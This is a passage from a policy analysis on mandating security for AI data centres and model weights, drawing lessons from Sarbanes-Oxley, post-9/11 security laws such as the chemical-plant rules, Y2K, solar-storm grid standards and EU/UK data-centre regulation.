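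Romano called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance", arguing that Congress legislated in a panic and chose remedies that the available research did not support. Of 16 studies of fully independent audit committees, which the Act requires, ten found no improvement. Of 25 studies on consulting by auditors, 19 did not support a ban. Congress heard 63 witnesses in 17 hearings, and only five of the witnesses mentioned any data on auditor consulting. Romano wanted to make these measures optional and to require periodic review of all emergency legislation.

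Coates and Srinivasan also found little evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits, but they disagree about audit committees. Most of the studies they reviewed associated independence with better accounts, although association doesn't prove that one caused the other. They also reject the claim that the Act took corporate law away from the states. Their best argument is that Congress left the details of section 404, the Act's most hated provision, to the PCAOB, which could change its requirements and did relax them when they proved too expensive. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the Act was unevenly drafted but attributed the ferocity of the attacks to legal scholars' faith that competition improves corporate law.

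Coates and Srinivasan call the research on the Act's net effect inconclusive, and only 19% of companies in the SEC's survey thought the benefits of section 404 exceeded its costs. Romano's criticism is less relevant to AI than the article's title suggests, because it is aimed mainly at the provisions on audit committees, consulting and loans to executives. The article expressly does not evaluate the creation of the PCAOB, and Romano found the evidence on certification mixed.

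### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB has survived a constitutional challenge, which the Supreme Court largely rejected in 2010, and a 2025 attempt to merge it into the SEC, which passed the House but not the Senate. On 1 October 2026 it published a revised agenda after seeking public comment on its agenda for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

The PCAOB is also easing its oversight of audit firms. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to change how it inspects them (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes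 investor advocate and other offices*). Industry fees protect the PCAOB from budget cuts by Congress, but not from policy changes at the SEC, which chooses its members.

### The argument for AI, premise by premise

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that the AI industry resembles corporate accounting before 2002 and proposes similar remedies: personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It is about what companies claim for their models' abilities and safety, not about how they guard data centres. Applied to AI compute, the argument would run as follows. AI companies report on their own security, outsiders cannot check what they report, and the companies have reasons to overstate it. Executive certification and licensed outside auditors would therefore help. (The proposed FRONTIER Act would license auditors for AI.)

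For the most part, AI companies report on their own security. But when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, every listed company already published accounts in a standard form, so executives had something definite to certify. AI companies have no equivalent security report, so a signature under "our security is adequate" would give very little assurance. The Act already covers listed chip makers and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, but section 404 concerns controls over financial reporting, not over model weights.

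Outsiders have a harder time judging an AI company's security than Enron's investors had judging its finances. A company that invents profits eventually runs short of cash, and a sceptic can look for signs of trouble in its published accounts. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so even the owner may never notice. A company also can't publish its defences in detail without helping attackers. Still, some outside firms do get to examine security. Accounting firms already issue "SOC 2" reports on the security controls of cloud companies, and AI laboratories hire specialist firms such as Irregular. These reports are usually confidential, and the company being examined has a large say in what they cover.

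The premise about incentives is the weakest. Executives can profit from false accounts through bonuses and share prices. An AI company might win customers or put off regulation by exaggerating its security, but it gains nothing from losing its weights. It is more likely to spend too little on security, because others would bear much of the harm from a theft, or to believe sincerely in defences that don't work. The threat of prison deters lying better than it deters honest overconfidence.

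Romano found only two studies of executive certification, both of a June 2002 SEC order that made the largest companies certify their accounts. One detected no reaction in share prices. The other found that investors welcomed early certification by banks, whose finances are hard for outsiders to assess. Neither tested whether certification prevents fraud. The case for outside auditors is stronger if someone inspects them, as the departure of the weaker audit firms suggests. Advocates of a Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI should probably put more weight on PCAOB inspections and less on executive certification.

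### What a compute mandate can borrow

Sarbanes-Oxley could build on existing accounting standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* explains that accountants and auditors work from common sets of principles and rules, and that Congress has left the profession largely to regulate itself. The SEC could therefore tell companies to assess their controls against a recognised framework, and more than a thousand audit firms were available to check the results. For AI compute, experts still disagree about RAND's higher security levels, and few firms can test a data centre's defences against a state attacker. If a law required audits next year, they would begin before auditors had a firm standard to apply. The standard must come first, or at least be developed enough that two competent assessors would usually reach the same verdict.

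Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under Section 404, a company can disclose a weakness, face complaints from its investors, and improve the following year. If its accounts turn out to be wrong, it can restate them, which doesn't give shareholders their money back but does correct the information everyone relies on. But once a hostile state has a copy of stolen weights, no later improvement in security gets it back. A compute mandate therefore has to require a minimum level of protection before the weights arrive at a site, whereas the Act could rely on disclosure afterwards. The Section 404 assessment also covers only whether controls were effective at the end of the financial year, while an intrusion can happen on any day.

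Public disclosure wouldn't suit data centres either, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. The Act's rules for auditors are a better model. The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, and may publish them if it doesn't. Confidential findings with a deadline would work in much the same way for data centres, but the regulator would need a threat other than publication, such as suspending the right to hold the weights.

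Exemptions based on company size would also need rethinking. They suit accounting because larger companies have more money at risk. In AI compute, a small cloud company may hold a copy of a very valuable model. Allen (2025) also told Congress that section 404(b) may reduce innovation at young firms for reasons unrelated to their size. It would make more sense to base obligations on what a site holds, so that a start-up with nothing worth stealing would be exempt however fast it grew.

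Certification is still worth having if it covers facts that an executive can know. A chief executive cannot honestly swear that no foreign intelligence service could get in, but can certify that the company has listed every site that holds a copy of the weights, reported every intrusion it knows of, and given its assessors full access. These statements are also much easier to prove false than a claim to be secure.

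Executives can vouch only for what their own company controls, and an AI developer often doesn't run the building or the management network. Companies that outsource their payroll faced the same problem under Section 404, and they commonly rely on a report from the payroll firm's auditor. A developer could ask its cloud company for a similar report if the contract gives it the right to one.

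## The analogy with security rules after 9/11

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed laws on guarding physical sites against determined intruders. These laws are closer to the problem at an AI data centre than Sarbanes-Oxley, which governs what companies publish about themselves. Congress took very different lengths of time to pass three of them.

### Three laws at three speeds

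| Sector | Law | Time after 9/11 | Enforced by | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, November 2001 | 10 weeks | TSA | Federal staff screen passengers and bags |
| Ports | Maritime Transportation Security Act, November 2002 | 14 months | Coast Guard | Ports and ships assess their weaknesses and follow an approved security plan |
| Chemical plants | A section of a spending law, October 2006 | 5 years | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | High-risk sites follow an approved security plan |

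Before 9/11, airlines hired private firms to screen passengers, and the firms usually paid screeners low wages. A month after the attacks, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to give the work to federal employees. House Republicans preferred private firms under federal supervision and held out for five weeks, then settled for trials with private screeners at five airports. The law relieved the airlines of an expensive job for which the public now blamed them, so they had little reason to resist it.

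Senators introduced the ports bill in July 2001 to address crime at seaports. After the attacks it became an anti-terrorism bill, but Congress argued for months over whether to fund it with cargo fees. The Coast Guard, which already policed the ports, took responsibility for the new rules. It had reviewed 3,000 security plans by the time the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (2006), a report on a bill that would have imposed similar duties on chemical plants.

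### Why chemical plants took five years

Officials knew about the danger well before 2001. A federal health agency reported in 1999 that security at chemical plants "ranged from fair to very poor", and the Justice Department concluded the following year that the plants would be attractive targets for terrorists. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 123 plants where a worst-case release could threaten at least a million people.

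The EPA came close to issuing a rule on its own. The Clean Air Act lets it control accidental releases of dangerous chemicals, and it considered using that power to make some 15,000 sites assess and improve their security. It gave up because it expected the industry to sue, according to Government Executive's *Bush not doing enough to protect chemical plants, critics contend* (2003). The Center for Public Integrity's *Former Bush EPA chief sounds alarm on chemical security* describes a later letter in which Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the EPA when it considered the rule, argued that the Act does cover chemical security.

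Senator Jon Corzine introduced a chemical security bill seven weeks after the attacks, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. It would have put the EPA in charge and, in some cases, made companies switch to less dangerous chemicals or processes. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, then led more than two dozen associations in a campaign against it. The associations thought the EPA was too strict and didn't want officials deciding how companies make chemicals.

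Common Cause's *Chemical Reaction* (2003) stresses the more than $50 million that the council and its members had given to politicians since 1995. The donations may have helped, but the report also includes a procedural explanation. Corzine had hoped to attach the text to the bill creating DHS, which had stalled over workers' rights with some 300 amendments waiting.

In early 2003, after complaints from the industry, the White House moved chemical security from the EPA to the new DHS, which had no power to require anything of chemical plants. Representative Joe Barton argued that a law was unnecessary because any one plant was an unlikely target and nobody could make a large site terrorist-proof. Security experts answered that an attack on some plant was realistic, even if each one was an unlikely target.

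The deadlock eased when the industry came to support regulation, and by 2005 the American Chemistry Council was asking for a federal law. The council already required its members to assess their sites, improve them and submit to an outside audit. But a fifth of the 3,400 sites that DHS considered high-risk did not take part in any measurable voluntary scheme. A law would impose the same costs on those competitors, and the council hoped it would also override a patchwork of state rules. In October 2006 Congress added a short section to DHS's annual spending law. It barred DHS from insisting on any particular security measure and exempted water-treatment plants and many waterside refineries. The authority it gave DHS would last only three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

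The 9/11 attacks clearly triggered the aviation law and probably sped up the ports law. They are less likely to have triggered the chemical law, because nobody had attacked a chemical plant and the timing depended so much on the industry's change of position. Similarly, a theft of model weights could lead to quick rules for AI developers but none for years for the companies that own the data centers.

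### How the chemical rules worked

DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, later ran the programme. It is the closest existing model for data centres, and it had seven steps:

1. An appendix listed about 300 chemicals, each with a threshold quantity. Any site that held that quantity, for however short a time, came under the rules, as CISA's *CFATS Rulemaking* explains.
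2. Within 60 days the site had to file an online return, called a Top-Screen, stating what it held.
3. CISA weighed the site's vulnerability, the consequences of an attack and the level of threat (CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology* sets out all three). It then either released the site or placed it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 for the highest risk.
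4. A site in a tier assessed its own weaknesses against 18 performance standards, on matters such as fences, access control, staff vetting and cybersecurity.
5. It wrote a site security plan, tailored to its tier, showing how it would meet the standards.
6. Inspectors visited before CISA approved the plan, and were then supposed to return every two years.
7. A site that broke the rules received an order to put things right. If it ignored the order, it faced a fine of up to $25,000 a day, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw, and CISA could shut it down.

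Sorting sites into tiers was the most useful part. More than 43,000 sites had filed returns by November 2020, and CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics* shows only 3,281 of them still under the rules. Sites typically left the list by getting rid of a chemical, holding less of it or using a weaker concentration. By sparing these sites the paperwork, the tiers achieved some of what Corzine had wanted to order directly.

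However, CISA began its recurring compliance inspections only in March 2017, nearly ten years after the rules took effect. The programme also relied on sites to declare themselves. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The depot stored far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but had never filed a return. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) let officials presume that a site was high-risk if it failed to file, and CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2023) allowed a fine without a prior order. These powers are little use, though, against sites that officials don't know about.

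### The lapse of 2023

Congress renewed CFATS four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage just before the Senate's summer break, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Quick passage needs the consent of every senator. The program's legal authority expired on 28 July.

The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs at first but moved to a voluntary programme. They could no longer process the reports that sites sent in (Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*). On earlier visits, they had found alarm systems that nobody monitored, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks. Under the expired law, CISA could make a company fix these problems. Now, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, it can't compel a site to assess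 its security and has no way to identify which sites are high-risk.

Companies miss the staff vetting most. CISA had been checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it found 13 matches over the life of the programme. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Companies can't run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026. By then CISA had far fewer people to run one, because its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025.

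As of September 2026, Congress had not restored CFATS, although the regulation has not been repealed. The American Chemistry Council's *Congress Must Act* calls for restoring the program, two decades after the council led the campaign against Corzine's bill. It is unclear whether the lapse has made chemical plants less safe. CISA hasn't assessed the effects, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could use.

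A reasonable argument for expiry dates in security laws is that they force Congress to reconsider rules it may have passed in a panic. Romano wanted periodic review of emergency laws for that reason. But CFATS expired even though nearly every member of the House voted to keep it, and not because a review had found it inadequate. An expiry date allows a senator who can delay the renewal vote to end the law.

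The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, has run into the same problem. Paul, who now chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities want them extended to 2035. A law on federal data centres has lapsed too. A compute mandate would do better to require a review on a fixed date and keep its rules in force unless Congress votes to end them.

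### Replacing chemicals with compute

If Congress copied CFATS for data centres, it would first need a replacement for the list of chemicals. The two obvious candidates are an amount of compute and a class of model.

Officials can count chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. But a threshold based on chips would cover a huge site that only forecasts the weather and miss a small cloud company with a copy of a frontier model on a few disks. A threshold based on the model would cover that copy, but nobody can tell from outside which models a building holds. Using both would probably make sense. Any site above a certain size would file a return, as would a site of any size with a listed model, and the model would determine the tier. Developers would also have to report where they send their weights, so that officials could check one set of returns against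 the other, a check CFATS did not have for the depot in West.

| CFATS step | Version for AI compute | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold quantity | Number of chips, or any copy of a listed model | Yes |
| Return within 60 days | Return before the weights arrive | Only with the new timing |
| Four risk tiers | Tiers set by the most dangerous model a site may hold | Yes |
| 18 performance standards | Less about fences, more about networks and staff | In part |
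| Site security plan | Joint plan by landlord, cloud company and developer | In part |
| Inspection every two years | Visits plus constant monitoring | Poorly on its own |
| Fines and closure | Fines and an order to remove the weights | Yes |

Stealing a tonne of chlorine means getting a lorry through the gate, so fences and guards provide much of the protection at a chemical plant. Model weights can be stolen over a network without anyone entering the site. Cybersecurity was one of 18 standards under CFATS, but it would have to be the core of a scheme for data centres. Location also matters less for data centres. A chlorine tank is more dangerous next to a city, but stolen weights can do as much harm whether they were taken from rural Wyoming or New Jersey.

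The other difficulty is that a data centre's risk can change overnight. Suppose a cloud company's site runs a bank's fraud checks in January and falls into no tier. In March a developer rents half the chips and loads a frontier model. CFATS gave a site 60 days to report a material change (CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Top-Screen Tips*), so under the same rule the company's report would be due in May. Only then would officials assign a tier and ask for a plan, and the developer might have left by the time an inspector arrived.

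The remedy is for officials to approve each site for a certain tier in advance, and to bar anyone from loading a model there that belongs in a higher tier. American laboratories must already register in this way before they receive the most dangerous pathogens. Developers as well as sites would have to follow the rule, since developers decide where the weights go.

Two features of CFATS would transfer surprisingly well to AI. The tiers would reward a developer for keeping its weights at fewer sites, just as they rewarded a chemical company for storing less. EPA officials had wanted plants to ask whether they needed six months' supply of a chemical or only one month's, and a developer could similarly ask how many copies of its weights it needs. Government vetting of staff would also be valuable, because an AI company can check an applicant's references but can't search intelligence files for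 links to a foreign spy agency. Like the chemical companies, it might accept a good deal of regulation to get that help.

### The cost-benefit objection

A more basic objection is that much of the security spending after 9/11 was a waste of money. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied a standard test to it. They calculated the benefit of a security measure as follows:

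*benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk*

The probability is what it would be without the new measures. For the cost, Mueller and Stewart used the rise in annual federal, state and local spending since 2001, including spending on intelligence. That rise had reached $75 billion by 2009. They left out private spending, delays at airports and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending cut it by another 45 percentage points. They chose these percentages, which nobody had measured, to favour the spending.

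They then calculated how often attacks would have to succeed, without the new measures, for the spending to break even. If each attack causes $100 million of damage, the break-even rate is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year.

| Losses per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A successful version of the 2010 Times Square car bomb | 1,667 a year |
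| $1 billion | – | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 (upper estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in Manhattan | 1 every 30 years |

The result doesn't depend much on the guess about effectiveness. Even if the new spending had cut the risk by 90 percentage points, it would have been justified only if there were more than 800 attacks of the smallest kind to defend against each year.

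One reply is that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that the risk without the spending would have been near the level regulators usually consider unacceptable only if the spending prevented more than 3,000 deaths a year in the United States. They add that the plots uncovered since 9/11 would have killed far fewer people even if all had succeeded. This is a strong answer, but it can't count plots that would-be attackers never began because the target looked too hard.

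Another reply is that the spending does pass the test if it prevents a nuclear attack that would otherwise happen once in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart accept the arithmetic but say that anyone who believes this should spend the money on nuclear terrorism specifically. They also accept that a war after an attack could push the losses into the trillions, but their remedy is for governments not to overreact. That is sound advice, but the United States did go to war after 9/11, so it seems odd to leave the cost of a likely overreaction out of the estimate.

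Their critique also concerns total spending, and they say that particular measures may be worth the money. In earlier work on aviation, they found that reinforced cockpit doors passed a cost-benefit test but air marshals did not. CFATS was cheap by comparison with the total. The House Rules Committee's *Garbarino Amendment* would have set aside $70 million to run it. If that paid for one year and CFATS cut the risk by 45%, it would break even if terrorists would otherwise carry out one $5 billion attack on a chemical plant every 32 years. Including what companies spent on guards and fences could make the break-even rate several times higher, but it would still be far below 33 such attacks a year.

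Mueller and Stewart also found a mistake that designers of data-centre tiers should avoid. DHS often gave possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying the scores would give it zero.

### Guarding against the last attack

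Airport security shows how closely rules can follow the most recent plot. After a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, screeners began asking passengers to take off their shoes, and TSA dropped the practice only in 2025. Limits on liquids followed a 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. In 2010, after a man hid a bomb in his underwear, DHS began installing full-body scanners, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. GAO had called a cost-benefit study of the scanners important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign of one. Crews and passengers had stopped both the shoe bomber and the underwear bomber.

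Some protection against a repeat is sensible, because a method that has worked once attracts imitators. Such protection is most useful when it blocks a whole class of attacks. A reinforced cockpit door stops a hijacker whether he carries a knife or a gun, while a rule about shoes covers only one hiding place. But the door also created a new risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

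CFATS was less tied to the methods of past attacks, since it sorted sites largely by what an attacker could do with their chemicals. But it was still a law about terrorism, and no terrorist is known to have caused the explosion at the depot in West.

If someone steals a frontier model, politicians will want rules about whatever the thief exploited, such as a bribed engineer or a backup system. A limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights would help in both cases.

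## Mandates adopted before a crisis

An anticipatory mandate is one that a government adopts because of a forecast, before the harm it guards against has occurred in that sector. The chemical-plant rules of 2007 seem to fit, since no terrorist had attacked an American chemical plant, but Congress came to see the subject as urgent because of an attack on other targets. Such rules respond to a crisis in another sector, or sometimes in another country. That crisis brings public attention and some proof that the danger is real, whereas officials who have only a forecast must persuade people without either. Many rules respond to both a forecast and a crisis elsewhere, so it helps to ask what harm the sector had already suffered and what made officials act when they did.

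### The year 2000

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 1 January 2000 as a day in 1900. The SEC gradually tightened its requirements for the firms it supervised. From July 1998 it made certain brokers report on their preparations, and that October it also required a report by an independent accountant. It brought proceedings against firms that failed to file. Finally, the SEC's *Year 2000 Operational Capability Requirements for Registered Broker-Dealers and Transfer Agents* (1999) required brokers to have their essential systems ready by 31 August 1999 or certify that they would fix them by 15 November. Brokers that did neither risked having to stop trading.

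The SEC presumed that a broker was not ready if it had no written procedures for finding faults or hadn't tested its repairs. Two firms suggested letting brokers tell clients how ready they were instead, but the SEC kept the requirement. It also refused to exempt small brokers, because even a small one could feed corrupted data into other firms' systems. However, it narrowed the presumption for systems that a supplier controlled, since a broker could hardly vouch for those.

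Of about 9,500 registered firms, only 23 brokers and one transfer agent (a firm that records who owns shares) needed the extra time. All of them certified that they were ready, according to Financial Planning's *Brokers, Transfer Agents Said to be Y2K Ready*.

The Year 2000 mandate was clearly anticipatory, but unusually easy to justify. Everyone knew the date of the crisis, engineers could find the fault by reading the code, and no enemy was adapting to the repairs. Even so, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that February that it could not predict what would happen, because "the data simply does not exist".

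The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, and the failures that followed were minor. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee concluded that the effort had been justified. It also reported that forecasters had expected 2–3% of chips embedded in equipment to fail, while tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* criticizes the committee for not inquiring deeply into whether the money was well spent. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reported that a House subcommittee also approved of the federal share without investigating waste, and took heavy spending by companies as a sign that the money was needed. Companies were ready, but nobody knows how much less spending would have been enough to prepare them.

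### Solar storms

A solar storm disturbs the earth's magnetic field and sends electric currents through the ground into the power grid, where they can overheat transformers or make the voltage collapse. A storm in 1989 left six million people in Quebec without power for nine hours, according to Courthouse News. The United States had no mandatory standard for this danger until FERC ordered one 24 years later, in *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013).

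The Quebec blackout is unlikely to have triggered the standard. FERC could not order one until 2005, and it based its decision on studies published between 2004 and 2012. Experts at its 2012 conference did cite the blackout as proof that the danger was real. Waggel's *Addressing Space Weather Impacts on the US Electric Grid* lists solar storms that disturbed power grids going back to at least 1940. The standard was therefore early as protection against a collapse of the US grid, but decades late as protection against damage from solar storms in general.

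FERC acted while experts still disagreed about how much harm a severe geomagnetic storm could do. According to one study, it could permanently damage transformers, while NERC thought the worst case was a voltage collapse. FERC reasoned that even a blackout without lasting damage justified a rule. A speaker for the electric utilities had said mandatory rules would be premature until system-wide studies were complete.

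A regulator of AI compute could likewise require defences against criminal gangs without first settling whether any site can withstand a top-priority state operation.

FERC split the mandate into two stages. NERC had six months to propose standards on operating procedures, and 18 months to propose standards requiring grid owners to assess their equipment against a benchmark geomagnetic storm and plan protection where they found weaknesses. FERC had originally suggested deadlines of 90 days and six months. It approved the standard on procedures in June 2014, in *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations*, and the one on assessments in September 2016, in *Order No. 830*.

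### Data centres in the EU and the UK

NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that covers many sectors, including companies that provide data-centre services to others. It is largely anticipatory for data centres, which the European Commission proposed to include in December 2020, less than three months before a fire destroyed a data centre of the cloud company OVH in Strasbourg. The directive as a whole is not anticipatory, because hackers had already attacked several of the sectors it covers.

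The NIS2 directive works through national laws, and Shoosmiths' *NIS2 is here* dates its effect from 18 October 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements and applies directly to data-centre providers and some other digital businesses. It entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts the requirements into 13 groups. A company may skip some requirements if they are not appropriate or feasible, but it must document why.

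In 2020 the UK committed to managing the risks to its data infrastructure better. A consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), set out a "precautionary case" for regulation, arguing that a failure could harm the country far more than it harmed the operator. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. The designation imposed no requirements on operators, so it was not a mandate. In March 2026 the UK government's *Data centres* noted that data centres still faced no minimum cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create some.

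The government has partly relied on crises in other sectors to justify the Bill, including the 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the NHS (The London Weekly's *Tough new cyber laws to shield NHS, transport and energy*). It can also point to July 2022, when two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in a heatwave and three hospitals lost most of their clinical IT systems. But the plan predated the heatwave, and no attacker was involved, so the duties to keep intruders out are still mostly anticipatory.

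As of 5 December 2026, the Bill is not law. On 24 November the House of Commons rejected a House of Lords amendment by 260 votes to 98, as Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The Lords will return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, ministers must bring the duties into force through secondary legislation. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expects operators to get a lead-in period.

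| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill before Parliament |
| Operators covered | Companies that provide data-centre services to others | Sites of at least 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW if the owner alone uses them |
| Main security duty | Assess risks, treat them and test the defences regularly | Take "appropriate and proportionate" measures |
| Physical threats | Protection against fire, flood, power failure and intruders | Details to follow in secondary legislation and a code of practice |
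| Suppliers | Security clauses in contracts with direct suppliers | Separate duties for some critical suppliers |
| Incidents | Report significant ones to the national authority | First report within 24 hours, fuller one within 72, then notice to affected customers |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Ofcom, the communications regulator, with inspections and fines |

In the EU, some of an operator's customers must also comply with NIS2. Bird & Bird's *Implications of EU Network Directive for Data Center Owners* warns operators to expect compliance checks and contract terms from these customers as well as from regulators.

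Neither regime sets a particular level of protection for model weights. The British thresholds are based on electrical capacity, and a few racks of chips holding a frontier model would use well under 1 MW. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan defends capacity as a proxy for importance and adds that the Bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites if essential services depend on them. Those rules wouldn't cover a small site whose only important customer was an AI developer, unless the law treated AI development as an essential service.

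Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, with fines of up to 10% of a company's local turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

### The case for acting early

The argument for an early mandate on AI compute has four premises, and each faces a serious objection.

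Buildings and hardware take years, and one group drafting a standard for SL5, the top of RAND's scale, thinks work on them has to start now if sites are to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, put current UK capacity at about 2 gigawatts and the expected need in 2030 at about 6. If that forecast is right, most of the capacity a British rule would cover in 2030 has yet to be built. But the threat may change before the buildings open. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rules for large data centres on the assumption that frontier training will keep needing huge, visible clusters of chips, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training across many sites. That possibility is a good reason not to design everything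 around one giant campus. It matters less for measures such as limits on outgoing data, which would be useful at a site of any size.

Adding security later costs more than building it in. FERC expected that some grid equipment would not be worth retrofitting and suggested that owners might isolate it instead. Estimates for Year 2000 computer repairs often rose as the work went on. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million, according to the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. These figures show only that companies underestimated the cost of late repairs, since nobody knows what earlier repairs would have cost. An early standard may also lock in the wrong design. Countries that started their Year 2000 repairs late worked faster than expected, partly because they could learn from those that started earlier.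 A performance standard reduces this risk, but builders still have to choose a design before pouring concrete.

The strongest premise for adopting a mandate before a crisis is that stolen weights cannot be recalled, which rules out the usual approach of learning from the first disaster. The premise is politically weak because companies pay for protection immediately, while nobody can point to the theft it prevented. The Year 2000 repairs had the same problem, even though everyone could see the date pass safely. The harm from a theft may also shrink over time as newer models, including free ones, overtake the stolen one.

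Rules written in panic are worse. Romano made this case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and TSA had to rewrite its pipeline measures within a year. But without a crisis, political support is thin. The UK has spent six years getting from a commitment to a Bill that is still not law. Acting before a crisis also doesn't guarantee time to prepare. The SEC's Year 2000 rule took effect on 30 August 1999, one day before its first deadline. Attaching security measures to a law that has to pass anyway, as Congress did with AI in its 2025 defence law, helps get them adopted before a crisis. Otherwise they may well come too late.

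### Obligations that tighten in phases

Governments can start early without committing to every detail by introducing a mandate in phases. Belfield suggests first requiring companies to give the government information. Developers would report planned frontier training runs and how they protect their weights, and companies with large data centres would report those facilities. As models became more dangerous, regulators could require a risk assessment before training, make the security requirements stricter and more specific, and audit how the largest data centres use their chips. Inspections could follow. Governments could deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

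DSIT's 2023 consultation proposed a simpler version. All operators in scope would meet a baseline, and the government could impose stricter requirements if the industry didn't reduce the risks enough.

The main weakness of such plans is that someone has to decide when the next phase begins. FERC set dates for NERC. DSIT would have relied on a judgment about the industry's performance, and Belfield relies on rising risk, which a developer and a regulator could argue about for years. Dates are easier to enforce, though they may come too early or too late.

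The usual order also works badly for data centres. FERC began with operating procedures because grid owners could adopt them quickly, and left decisions about equipment for later. If a government did the same for AI compute, companies would keep building insecure sites during the first phase. The government should start with the few measures that an operator can't add to a finished building, and require reports at the same time because they cost little.

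### A timing example

Whether acting early saves money depends partly on how likely a crisis is and how much of the early work would have to be redone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building in security now costs 100, while waiting carries a 30% chance of a crisis that would cost 200 in retrofits and 300 in losses. The expected cost of waiting is 30% of 500, or 150, so acting early saves 50. But if half of the early work turns out to be wrong and has to be redone at the same price, acting early also costs 150.

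In general, early action is cheaper when

*C × (1 + f) < p × (R + L)*

where *C* is the cost of building in security now, *f* the share of that work that must be redone, *p* the chance of a crisis if the government waits, *R* the cost of retrofits and *L* the losses. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of waiting | Share of early work that can fail before waiting is cheaper |
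|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50% |
| Chance of a crisis 20% | 100 | None |
| Chance of a crisis 40% | 200 | 100% |
| Building in costs 125 | 150 | 20% |
| Retrofits cost 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Losses of 600 | 240 | More than 100% |
| Losses of 100 | 90 | Waiting is already cheaper |

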